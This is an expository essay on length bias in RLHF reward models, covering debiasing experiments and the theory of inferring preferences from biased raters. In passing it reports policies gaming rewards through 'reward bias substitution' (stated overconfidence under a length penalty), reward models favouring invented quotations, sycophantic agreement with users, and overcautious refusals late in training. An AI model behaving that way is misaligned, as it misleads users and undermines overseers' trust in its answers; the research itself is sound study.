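Using length raises the rater's accuracy by two points, but regressing it out afterwards lowers accuracy by eight. Why does the debiased score do worse than a score that never used length?

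The combined judgment rises by 0.5 points, on average, for each extra unit of length. Only 0.29 of this comes from the rater's bonus for length. The other 0.21 (0.43 × 0.5) comes from reading, because longer answers really are better and the rater partly notices. Regressing out subtracts the full 0.5 and leaves

0.43 × reading − 0.21 × length.

When two answers read equally well, this score ranks the shorter one higher, although the longer one is more likely to be better. Ideally, rewritten pairs or a large supply of ties would remove only the 0.29. The ranking would then be the same as from reading alone, with 75% of pairs correct.

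If the reward model's only inputs are the reading and the length, any useful score that is uncorrelated with length must be proportional to reading − 0.5 × length. A decorrelated head and a projection along the direction that separates naturally long answers from short ones would therefore also rank 69% correctly. Even a perfect reading of quality would rank only 83% correctly after length is regressed out, because quality is partly correlated with length.

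### After padding, and with a better rater

Suppose training then pads the policy's answers until length and quality are unrelated. With the weights unchanged, the combined judgment ranks 72% of pairs correctly, the debiased score 73% and reading alone 75%. Length is now noise, and the debiased score does slightly better than the combined judgment because it gives length less weight relative to reading, though in the wrong direction. If the developer refitted the slope on the padded answers, it would be 0.29, and regressing length out would leave only reading.

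With the old weights, including the length bonus is more accurate than reading alone only when the correlation between length and quality is above about 0.28. A developer who removes the direct effect of length gives up two points of accuracy in the original environment to avoid losing three after padding.

If the variance of the reading noise in the original environment is cut to 0.1, perhaps by giving the rater more time and a medical reference book, the best weights become 0.88 for reading and 0.06 for length. The combined judgment correlates 0.955 with quality, and reading alone correlates 0.953. Both rank about 90% of pairs correctly, so the developer could ignore length with almost no loss of accuracy. Regressing length out would still reduce accuracy to 80%, because it would remove quality that the rater had correctly recognised.

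The example assumes that the rater knows the correlation and uses the best weights. Real raters may give length too much weight, but some excess does little harm. In the original environment, a rater who doubled the length bonus relative to reading would be right 76% of the time, and one who tripled it would do as well as a rater who relied on reading alone. Regressing length out gives 69% accuracy in all these cases, because it leaves the same mixture of reading and length whatever the size of the bonus.

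The example also assumes that reading errors are unrelated to length, that the relations are linear, and that the reward model reproduces the rater's judgments exactly. Real preference data record only choices, and raters compare answers to the same question rather than answers drawn at random. The exact percentages therefore don't apply to real reward models, but wherever longer answers are visibly better, subtracting the whole correlation will penalise some of that quality.

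Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two causes of overcorrection that fit this example. A developer may subtract too much of a cue that has no bearing on quality, which subtracting less would fix. Or the developer may subtract an informative part of the cue, which subtracting less generally doesn't fix. Lamparth and colleagues suggest trying corrections of different strengths and measuring the true quality of each resulting policy. Every subtraction lowers accuracy with the ideal rater in the original environment, but a moderate subtraction raises it with a rater who triples the bonus.

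## What happened when reward models were debiased?

In the worked example, regressing length out of a good rater's judgments made them less accurate. Researchers who debiased real reward models have also seen accuracy fall. But they usually measure accuracy as agreement with the raters, so a fall doesn't by itself show that the correction removed anything true.

### Three length corrections on the same data

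Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, trained four reward models on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. All four started from Vicuna-7B, a small language model. The first had no correction. For the second, the researchers balanced the data by length. The third used ODIN, which discards its length head after training. The fourth kept both heads and combined them as

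score = quality score + w × length score,

where the model works out the weight w from the question. Bu and colleagues argue that people want more detail for some questions than for others. A request to explain something as if to a five-year-old calls for a longer answer than a question about what makes garlic taste spicy.

| Reward model | Agreed with raters | Disagreed when raters chose the longer answer | Disagreed when raters chose the shorter answer |
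|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive weight | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Bu and colleagues call the pairs in the third column "length-sensitive" and those in the fourth "length-neutral", but they sorted the pairs only by which answer won, not by whether the question called for detail. The failure rates therefore don't show that the adaptive model can identify questions that call for detail. A separate test on Reddit questions gives some evidence that it can, because the way its reliance on length varied across topics such as baking and legal advice more closely matched the raters' preferences.

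The researchers interpret the second and third rows as overcorrection, since both models failed more often when the longer answer had won. But a successful correction could produce the same pattern. If raters like length for no good reason, a short answer needs clearly better content to win, while a long answer can win with slightly worse content. A reward model that judged content perfectly would then disagree with the raters mostly on pairs that the longer answer won.

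The loss of agreement under the two standard corrections is fairly robust. With two other language models, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, agreement fell by between 3.6 and 5.7 points. It fell by more than six points on Stack, a set of technical questions, but barely fell on a set of general conversations. Lamparth and colleagues report that Singhal and colleagues had earlier found a larger drop, from 61.5% to 52.6%, after balancing WebGPT.

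There is less support for the adaptive weight. It did better than both standard corrections in every test, but scored 0.3 to 1.7 points below the uncorrected model on Stack and with both of the other language models. Bu and colleagues give no margins of error, so its one-point lead on WebGPT may be due to chance.

They also trained a policy with each reward model. GPT-4o then compared the other policies' answers with those of the policy trained with the uncorrected reward model, which averaged 261 tokens.

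| Reward model used in training | Average length | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | 125 tokens | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 tokens | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| Adaptive weight | 228 tokens | 37% | 35% | 28% |

GPT-4o may itself be biased towards longer answers, which could explain many of the balanced policy's losses, since its answers were less than half as long as its opponent's. That bias can't explain the adaptive policy's lead, because that policy's answers were shorter than the ones they beat. The lead is the best evidence for the adaptive method, though it comes from a single training run.

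### Reward models that penalise padding

Fein and colleagues used a standard that doesn't depend on raters, which was whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct. They tested how often five reward models chose a correct solution over an incorrect one. Each correct solution appeared in a short form and a padded form, and the incorrect solutions were about as long as the short form. A reward model that judged only by correctness would choose the correct solution equally often in either form. The researchers then removed the length direction from each model's activations and repeated the test.

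| Reward model | Chose the short correct answer, before → after | Chose the padded correct answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

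DeBERTa could not distinguish right solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but it chose the padded answer 84% of the time. The four newer models favored shorter answers. The AllenAI model picked the correct answer 81% of the time when that answer was short. When the correct answer was padded, the model picked it only 56% of the time and chose a shorter, wrong answer the other 44%.

Developers had curated the newer models' training data to discourage a preference for verbose answers, and Fein and colleagues think this caused the reversal. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training the same model with and without the curation. Some of the dislike of padding may also come from raters, since people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study rejected padded answers two thirds of the time. The penalty for padding often outweighed correctness, which is more clearly a fault than the dislike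 itself.

Removing the length direction narrowed the gap for every model but rarely closed it. The AllenAI model's gap shrank from 25 points to 6 and Skywork Qwen 8B's from 14 to 3. The change for Skywork Llama 8B was too small to be significant. The newer models were about as accurate as before on short answers. DeBERTa's accuracy fell to roughly chance on both short and long answers, because it had relied almost entirely on length.

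On RewardBench 2, a broader test of reward models, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues describe this as no significant degradation, meaning they could rule out a loss of more than five points. A smaller loss is still possible, and the AllenAI model's accuracy fell by 1.9 points.

The same edit reduced the correlation between score and length in RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa, but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 for the AllenAI model. If the AllenAI model had been penalising length unfairly, correcting that should raise the correlation. In that case, a developer who aimed for zero correlation would have made the bias worse.

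### Hedging, confidence and agreement

Reward models also give lower scores to answers that express doubt. When Fein and colleagues began correct answers with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. On mathematics questions, Skywork Llama 8B scored a hedged wrong answer above a plainly stated wrong answer less than 1% of the time, although hedging is surely better when the answer is wrong.

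Reward models' bias against hedging may come partly from raters. Lamparth and colleagues cite studies in which raters marked down expressions of uncertainty and noticed fewer factual errors in assertive answers. When a person hedges, it can be a reasonable sign that their answer is wrong, but it was not in this experiment, because the researchers added the same words to right and wrong answers.

Removing a direction for hedging brought the average hedging penalty close to zero in every model. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Skywork Llama 8B had almost always scored the plain version of a correct answer higher than the hedged one. After the edit, it scored the plain version higher on 65% of the questions where it ranked the correct answer first, and on 34% of the others. This suggests the model contained some information about which questions it could judge, which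 its blanket penalty on hedging had hidden.

Another test had less uniform results. Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model should favour "high" on questions it can answer and "low" on those it can't. They measured this with a correlation, then removed the directions for confidence at half and full strength.

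| Reward model | Before | Half removed | Fully removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Full debiasing doubled the correlation for Skywork Qwen 8B, whose preference for high confidence was apparently mostly bias. It eliminated most of the correlation for the other two models, whose preferences had contained real information about their own knowledge. Debiasing at half strength harmed none of the three. This is unusually direct evidence that debiasing can remove knowledge along with error, and that the same correction can help one reward model and damage another. However, this knowledge is the reward model's own, and the experiment doesn't trace it to the raters.

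Agreement with the user was harder still to correct, because a direction that represents agreement alone doesn't indicate whether the user is right. The researchers had a simulated user suggest an answer and measured how often the reward model went along with it. On one group of questions, Skywork Qwen 8B accepted a wrong suggestion 36.5% of the time when it would otherwise have chosen correctly, and a right suggestion 57.0% of the time when it would otherwise have been wrong. After the edit, these figures fell to 16.0% and 16.8%, so the edit removed more helpful agreement than harmful agreement.

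### A length penalty during training

A correction that looks harmless on a reward model may still have side effects when a policy is trained with that model. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Skywork Llama 8B as the reward model. They deducted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, and ran each version four times. They tested the policies on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the policy answers in its own words. For TriviaQA, the policy also stated the probability that its answer was right.

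| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 188 tokens | 170 tokens |
| MMLU accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answer had the higher stated confidence | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The last row gives the chance that a correct answer came with higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, which would be 50% if confidence were unrelated to correctness. All the changes between no penalty and 8 points are significant except the one in MMLU.

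Lamparth and colleagues think the policy exchanged one way of earning reward for another, which they call "reward bias substitution". Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already favour confident answers. But they did not check whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change. Average stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 with the larger one. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 extra points and higher confidence for only 4, so the penalty may simply have been too strong.

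The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the 41% figure runs from 29% to 52%, and the experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can do harm that MMLU doesn't detect, but weak evidence about how often this happens.

Other work makes substitution more plausible in general. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit that tested 17 features of answers on the same reward model. The reward model favoured ten of them, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations, although a stronger language model rated them negatively. They also cite researchers who tried a length penalty with other models and saw overcautious refusals late in training.

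### Six outcomes and one test score

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result of a correction by comparing policies trained with and without it. They check whether true quality changed and whether any spurious feature other than the target changed.

| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Success with a side effect |
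| Stayed the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They add a category for corrections whose outcome depends on the data used to build them. For example, a correction based on people's choices might succeed where one based on a language model's choices overcorrects.

Developers usually evaluate a correction on a fixed set of answers, such as RewardBench. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can always distinguish success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

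A simple case shows why, using the earlier formula in which training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(score/λ). Suppose the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, which are normally distributed, and a correction removes a bonus of b points per unit of length. The average of any feature in the trained policy's answers then changes by

−(b/λ) × (covariance of that feature with length).

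The covariance, which measures how two features vary together, is taken across the starting model's answers. If b equals λ and each feature has a standard deviation of 1, the correction lowers average length by 1. It also raises accuracy by 0.2 if accuracy has a correlation of −0.2 with length, or lowers it by 0.2 if the correlation is +0.2. Confidence rises if the starting model's longer answers are less confident, and doesn't change if confidence and length are unrelated.

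Combining the two possibilities for accuracy with the two for confidence gives four starting models and four different outcomes. The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in all four cases, so the test scores are too. The proof similarly uses four starting models, with normally distributed features.

Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts whose writers had behaved badly, according to other users. Responses that endorsed the writer's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. A length penalty could therefore encourage flattery, but sycophancy did not change significantly in their own training runs.

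The theorem shows that a test score can mislead, but not that it usually does. In an experiment the researchers cite, the RewardBench accuracy of ten reward models had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of using the models to pick the best of several answers, and 0.61 with the results of training policies on them. Such scores give a developer some information but don't prove success.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that comparing the two trained policies is enough to identify the outcome if the evaluator can measure true quality and every relevant spurious feature. This may be practical for mathematics, but for medical advice it requires expert verdicts, and raters' shortcuts were attractive because those verdicts were missing.

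A calibration method by Huang and colleagues estimates how scores rise with length across many answers and subtracts the trend. It cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to all questions were pooled. This figure is misleading because a reward model that picks the best answer compares answers to the *same* question, and there the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For Skywork Qwen 8B, the correlation within questions went from +0.07 to −0.14. When the reward models chose among 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, the calibration lowered average accuracy from 62.1% to 61.2%, and almost all of the loss came from the AllenAI model.

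### Reports of success

Most papers that propose a debiasing method report favourable results. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works, of which twelve reported better policies after debiasing, five had a loss of quality in at least one setting, and thirteen either did not measure the effect on policy quality or did not separate it from other changes. Lamparth and colleagues found two of the losses in their own re-tests, including one for the method of Fein and colleagues, which improved results for four of five reward models.

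None of the 30 studies reported enough to rule out substitution. Ruling it out is demanding because it requires tracking features that nobody was trying to change, and not doing so isn't evidence of harm. The twelve reports of improvement are decent evidence that debiasing often helps.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, thought earlier methods failed partly because they relied on scores rising linearly with length. They alternated between training a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone and training the reward model to make its scores uncorrelated with that prediction. The resulting curves rose steeply for short answers, flattened for long ones, and sometimes fell slightly at the end. Scores would flatten in roughly this way if extra words added less and less information, so the shape alone doesn't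 show that the preference for length was an error.

On a test set where the longer answer had won 58% of pairs, the corrected model agreed with raters less often when the longer answer had won and more often when the shorter one had. Overall agreement fell slightly. Bu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with standard corrections, but Zhao and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They point out that a model could get every pair in the first group right just by choosing the longer answer, so lower agreement there means that the model no longer relies on that shortcut.

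Their argument shows only that the lost agreement could be worthless, since raters may have had good reasons for some of those choices. The results for trained policies are more persuasive. Lamparth and colleagues report that the method produced shorter answers with higher length-controlled win rates in all seven settings tested, and that policies trained on its choices also did better on two other benchmarks.

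A length-controlled win rate estimates how often a policy would beat its opponent if their answers were equally long. The AlpacaEval benchmark calculates it by having a language model judge the answers, then adjusting statistically for the difference in length. Several other successes were measured this way, including Kim and colleagues' counterfactual rewriting method, which raised the rate from 19% to 37% while shortening answers.

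The adjustment is useful against a judge that rewards padding, but it treats the judge's preference for length as a bias to remove. If longer answers win partly because they contain something useful, the adjusted rate may undervalue them, so it can't show whether raters were right to favour length. The adjustment also doesn't remove the effect of length completely. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which the same model scored between 23% and 29% depending only on how long it was told to make its answers.

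Some favourable evidence avoids this problem. In a 2023 experiment by Shen and colleagues, also in the survey, human judges were free to reward length. They still preferred a policy trained with a length correction to one trained without it 57% of the time, counting ties as half, although the corrected policy gave shorter answers.

In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reduce the mutual information between a reward model's choices and a cue. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, so it captures curved relationships that an ordinary correlation can miss. They applied the method to length, formatting and sycophancy, and tested policies on general conversation and on tasks with known answers, including school mathematics and MMLU. They report less bias and better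 performance across benchmarks. Lamparth and colleagues object that these results don't separate the effect of removing the bias from a general improvement on the tasks.

Li and colleagues describe length as unrelated to quality, but they also explain that annotators are told to choose more informative answers, which are usually longer. On that account, length correlates with something raters were right to reward. Debiasing could still work well because a reward model, like the more accurate rater in the worked example, can read the information in an answer directly and has little need to infer it from the word count. If so, these successes are evidence mainly about qualities that a reward model can recognise in the text, and less about a dose that neither it nor the rater can check.

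### Were the raters right?

The mathematics experiments come closest to testing whether length carried information about correctness. In one test, Fein and colleagues padded solutions, which broke any natural link between length and correctness. That test could show whether reward models wrongly rewarded length, but not whether debiasing removed a useful cue. In another, the models chose among 64 solutions of naturally varying length for each problem. Removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, and none of the four newer models changed by more than 0.2 points.

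The correction did no harm there, but it had little chance to, because the newer models' scores were almost uncorrelated with length among solutions to the same problem, and those models could often identify a correct solution from its content. No human raters took part, so the result also doesn't show what raters know.

Bu and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of what is at stake with human labels. They imply that raters chose the longer answer in about 59 of every 100 test pairs. The uncorrected reward model chose it in about 74, and the model trained on balanced data in about 48. (A model can choose the longer answer more often than raters do without exaggerating their preference. If raters favoured it 60% of the time in every pair, the best single guess would be the longer answer every time.)

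Balancing therefore switched the model's choice from the longer answer to the shorter one in about 26 of every 100 pairs, ignoring any switches in the other direction. Raters had chosen the longer answer in about 15 of those pairs and the shorter one in about 11. That difference accounts for the fall in agreement of three or four points.

If experts who could check the facts would have preferred the longer answer in 18 of those 26 pairs, balancing made the reward model wrong in 10 more pairs per 100. If they would have preferred it in only 8, balancing made the model right in 10 more. Agreement with the original raters would have fallen by the same amount in both cases. Bu and colleagues had no expert verdicts on these pairs, so we can't tell from their results whether the correction removed the raters' knowledge or their mistakes.

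## Can a learner separate what raters know from what they get wrong?

Expert verdicts are expensive, so a developer might hope to extract more from the labels instead. The usual procedure assumes that raters make only random errors. A more sophisticated learner (a program that infers what people want from what they choose) would also estimate the raters' systematic errors and correct for them.

### Why choices alone are not enough

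Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no learner can separate what raters know from what they get wrong using behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives the value the person places on each outcome, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and contains all the person's biases. The learner observes only the actions, and any reward function is compatible with them, because the planner might produce the same actions whatever the person values.

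Suppose raters' choices follow the earlier formula, with β at 1 and a one-point bonus for length. The raters may value only content and add the point by mistake, or they may value length itself at one point and make no systematic mistakes.

| Longer answer's lead in content | Chance of choosing it, on both accounts | Better answer if the bonus is a mistake | Better answer if raters value length |
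|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 62% | shorter | longer |
| 0 | 73% | neither | longer |
| +1 | 88% | longer | longer |

The two accounts give the same probabilities for every pair a developer could show raters, so more labels can't separate them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post that discusses the theorem, compares this to two scientific theories whose predictions never differ. Unlike a scientist, who can use either theory, a developer has to choose between the accounts, because they differ on which answer is better and would lead to different trained policies.

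When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the theory that a person pursues their goals fairly well is about as simple as the theory that they want the exact opposite and fail to get it to the same degree. Some of the simplest theories are absurd, such as that the person values nothing and just happens to act this way, or that they value precisely the actions they take and never make a mistake. Standard reward modelling comes close to the second of these, since it treats every consistent tendency in the labels as something raters value.

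A sensible account is plausibly more complex than these absurd ones, but this is a conjecture. It has to include many details, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

People still often agree about one another's mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share "normative assumptions" about what people want and how they reason. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think she has the better cards. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and infer from his confidence that his cards are better. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help show which explanation is right, but only if the observer assumes that she acts sensibly on that knowledge.

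### What a known bias can reveal

If the developer already knows a person's bias, the bias can help reveal what that person wants. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people in small decision problems and altered one element of rational planning at a time, making some people short-sighted, for instance, and others too optimistic. A learner that knew exactly how each person departed from rationality then inferred what that person wanted. With enough observations, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality revealed more than perfect rationality did, at least at their most informative settings.

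The researchers explain this with a driver who has to merge between two cars. A far-sighted driver merges in much the same way however much they care about speed, so their behaviour reveals almost nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed goes off the road to overtake, while one who cares less merges. The simulation had four possible sets of preferences, which gave each a 25% chance at the start. After watching the far-sighted driver, the learner still gave the true set a probability of about 25%. After watching the most short-sighted one, it gave 50%. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the reported log losses.)

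The same can happen with raters. Suppose a shorter answer is better than a longer one by either half a point or two points. A rater who made no errors would pick the shorter answer in both cases, so the developer couldn't tell them apart. A rater who always adds one point to the longer answer would pick it in the first case and the shorter one in the second. A developer who knows about the extra point can then tell from the rater's choice whether the difference in quality is half a point or two.

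Random errors similarly carry information, because a reward model learns how much better one answer is from how often raters pick it. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, raters pick the better answer 62% of the time when it leads by half a point and 88% of the time when it leads by two. A perfect judge would pick it every time in both cases, so a reward model couldn't learn the size of the difference from those choices.

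Chan and colleagues found that a learner that assumed random errors instead of the real bias could reach worse conclusions than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one simulation, a short-sighted person walked to a small reward nearby because they couldn't see a larger one farther off. The learner inferred that the small reward must be nearly as good as the large one. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did better than one that assumed random errors.

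These were simulations, and the researchers told the learner what the bias was. A developer who wants to use a rater's length bonus this way first has to know that the bonus is a bias, and the labels don't show that.

### Learning the bias from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to make the learner discover the bias. Twelve kinds of simulated people moved around small mazes in which some squares carried rewards and others penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards, with or without random errors. A neural network learned how they planned, and the learner used it to infer which squares they valued. The researchers then measured how much of the maximum reward someone would collect by acting on those inferences.

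| What the learner assumed | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| People plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| People make random errors | 79.7% |
| It knows what people want in some mazes, and learns their biases there | 89.5% |
| People plan almost perfectly, and it learns the rest | 86.4% |
| Nothing about how well people plan | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. The learner with no assumption about planning recovered almost nothing of what people valued, but it best predicted what they would do. In mazes with the same rewards but new walls, it predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the learner that started from near-perfect planning. A reward model that predicts raters' choices more accurately may therefore be no closer to what they value.

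Learning the biases also reduced the reward recovered, because the neural network planned imprecisely. For people who planned perfectly, an exact model of their planning recovered 98% of the maximum reward, while the two successful learned models recovered about 87%. That exact model still recovered 96 to 99% for most people who had biases but made no random errors, even though it was wrong about how they planned. For some people who had biases and also made random errors, it recovered only 9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that learners need a middle ground between learning everything and assuming everything. A better network than those of 2019 would lose less reward to imprecise planning, but it couldn't supply the missing assumption in the last row.

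In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tried a more limited version of the third row, in which the learner estimates only β. They gave people a goal in a few practice tasks, estimated β from how closely the responses followed that goal, and used that β in other tasks. This improved the learner's inferences even when the people had systematic biases.

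They also found that it is safer to set β too low than too high. Suppose a rater picks an answer that is two points worse. The formula gives this choice a probability of 12% when β is 1 but only 0.25% when β is 3, so at the higher setting the learner treats one slip as strong evidence that its scores are wrong. But no single β can represent a preference for longer answers.

### Lowering the weight of suspect choices

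The method of Horter and colleagues, which lowers β for choices that an AI judge flags as possibly biased, sets β for each label by the formula

β = logistic(k(θ − D)),

where D is the judge's estimate of the probability that bias influenced the choice, θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With the settings for their larger data set (k = 30, θ = 0.4), β is practically 1 when D is 20%, and about 0.002 when D is 60%. The formula therefore works almost like a switch that keeps or discards each label.

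The earlier experiment, in which simulated raters favoured the biased answer three times out of four, used CogBias, which has about 29,000 usable cases and 29 types of bias. The researchers also tried other ratios and repeated the experiment on BRU, a set of 205 multiple-choice questions that covers eight biases and that a psychologist helped develop. The table gives the results for CogBias.

| Biased labels per correct label | Correct answers, β fixed at 1 | Correct answers, β lowered for suspect labels |
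|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

On BRU, lowering β raised accuracy from about 10% to 49%. The model had scored about 41% before any of this training, and with only 21 test questions, the eight-point gain over that score could be due to chance. The improvement on CogBias was large and clear, and the method did not significantly lower scores on a separate test of truthfulness.

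But how can giving a label less weight reverse an error that most raters share? Take one question with three biased labels and one correct label, and let d be the biased answer's lead in score. Training minimises

3 ln(1 + e^(−β₁d)) + ln(1 + e^(β₂d)),

where β₁ applies to the biased labels and β₂ to the correct one. At d = 0 the slope of this expression is (β₂ − 3β₁)/2. The correct answer ends up ahead only if the slope is positive, so its label must have more than three times the weight of each biased label. If all four labels have the same β, the biased answer leads by ln(3)/β. That is 1.1 points when β is 1 and 2.2 points when β is 0.5, so lowering β for the whole question makes the mistake *larger* once the model has fully fitted the data.

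An experiment on BRU is consistent with this. Accuracy was 9% when Horter and colleagues gave a question's biased and correct labels the same suspicion score, and 55% when the score depended on which answer the rater had chosen.

The method therefore needs some raters to have chosen correctly and a judge that can pick them out. If every rater chose the longer answer with the wrong dose, lowering β could at most remove the pair from the data. In the experiments, every question kept at least some correct labels, and the judge identified the more biased answer 98% of the time on BRU and 82% on CogBias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four where it was right less than 55% of the time.

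Much of the knowledge about which answers were right thus came from the judge, and some came from the researchers. The judge's verdicts on CogBias tended to be wrong for certain types of bias, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each type to find these cases and reverse them. They compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but not with training directly on the judge's verdicts. That comparison would show how much the raters' labels contributed.

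What counts as bias also depends on the judge's standard. This hardly matters for CogBias, where each question has an intended answer, but it matters a great deal for ordinary preference data. Suppose raters choose the longer answer in 80 of 100 pairs, and a developer has instructed the judge to treat favouring length as a bias. The judge flags all 80 labels, and their weights fall to nearly zero. The other 20 labels all favour the shorter answer, so the reward model learns to penalise length, even if the longer answer was better in 70 of the pairs. A judge instructed to value thoroughness might flag none of the 80.

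Horter and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by saying that they reinterpret choices only in situations where decades of experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is fair for sunk costs or the gambler's fallacy, but weaker for the Linda problem, their opening example, because psychologists still dispute what that experiment shows. It doesn't cover raters' preference for longer answers, which no such body of experiments has shown to be irrational.

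### Changing how raters judge

A developer could also change the raters' task instead of the learner. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues had people compare short routes in a delivery game. Each move subtracted one point, a coin added one and reaching the destination added 50. A rater can judge a route by the points it collects or by how good its decisions are, and these criteria can favor different routes. Over a short stretch, a van that picks up a coin while driving away from its destination may collect more points than one that takes the best road.

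The researchers tried to steer raters towards one standard or the other in three ways. Displaying the relevant number beside each route moved raters' choices clearly towards that standard. Training people to calculate the number also worked, with ten people in each group. In a different game, raters trained in the points standard still followed it more closely than untrained raters did, but training in the decision standard made no difference. The researchers suspect that the decision standard's calculation was too tiring.

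The third intervention changed only the question raters were asked. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards points. A question about better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, one of the new questions significantly shifted raters towards a standard it was not meant to promote.

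For most of the interventions, the learner also recovered the game's true rewards more often from the new labels. But training raters to count points gave worse results even though it made their choices fit the learner's assumptions better, so a better fit does not guarantee more useful labels.

The groups were small, and a delivery game with known rewards is much simpler than medical advice. Still, the experiments suggest that a developer should not ask raters only which answer they prefer. Asking both "Which answer is more likely to be accurate?" and "Which would you rather read?" separates what raters believe from what they like. If raters favour the longer answer only on the second question, the developer has no reason to treat its length as evidence about the dose. But neither question gives raters new medical knowledge, and they may answer both from the same quick impression.

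### Is there a true preference under the shortcut?

Horter and colleagues assume that raters have true preferences, which biases can hide. Behavioural economists often make the same assumption when they design policies to help people choose better. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman named this "preference purification".

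Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that preference purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. They see no general reason to believe that such an agent exists. In one experiment they discuss, students who chose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had just received the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. The difference looks irrational, but the experiment doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

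Hausman defended a limited form of purification with the case of Joe, who cares about his health but sometimes buys cake in a cafeteria and later regrets it. Hausman takes the regret as evidence that Joe really prefers fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, reply that Joe may care about small pleasures too. He regrets the cake when he is in front of a mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally have regretted bringing too little money to buy it. If asked which moment reflects his true self, Joe may answer differently depending on whether he is hungry.

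A rater's preference for length could depend on the situation. The same person might want 300 words about a medicine when reading at a desk and 120 when reading on a phone in a pharmacy. If no single preference holds in both places, a developer who "debiases" the choice made at the desk is deciding which situation should count, rather than uncovering what the rater really wants.

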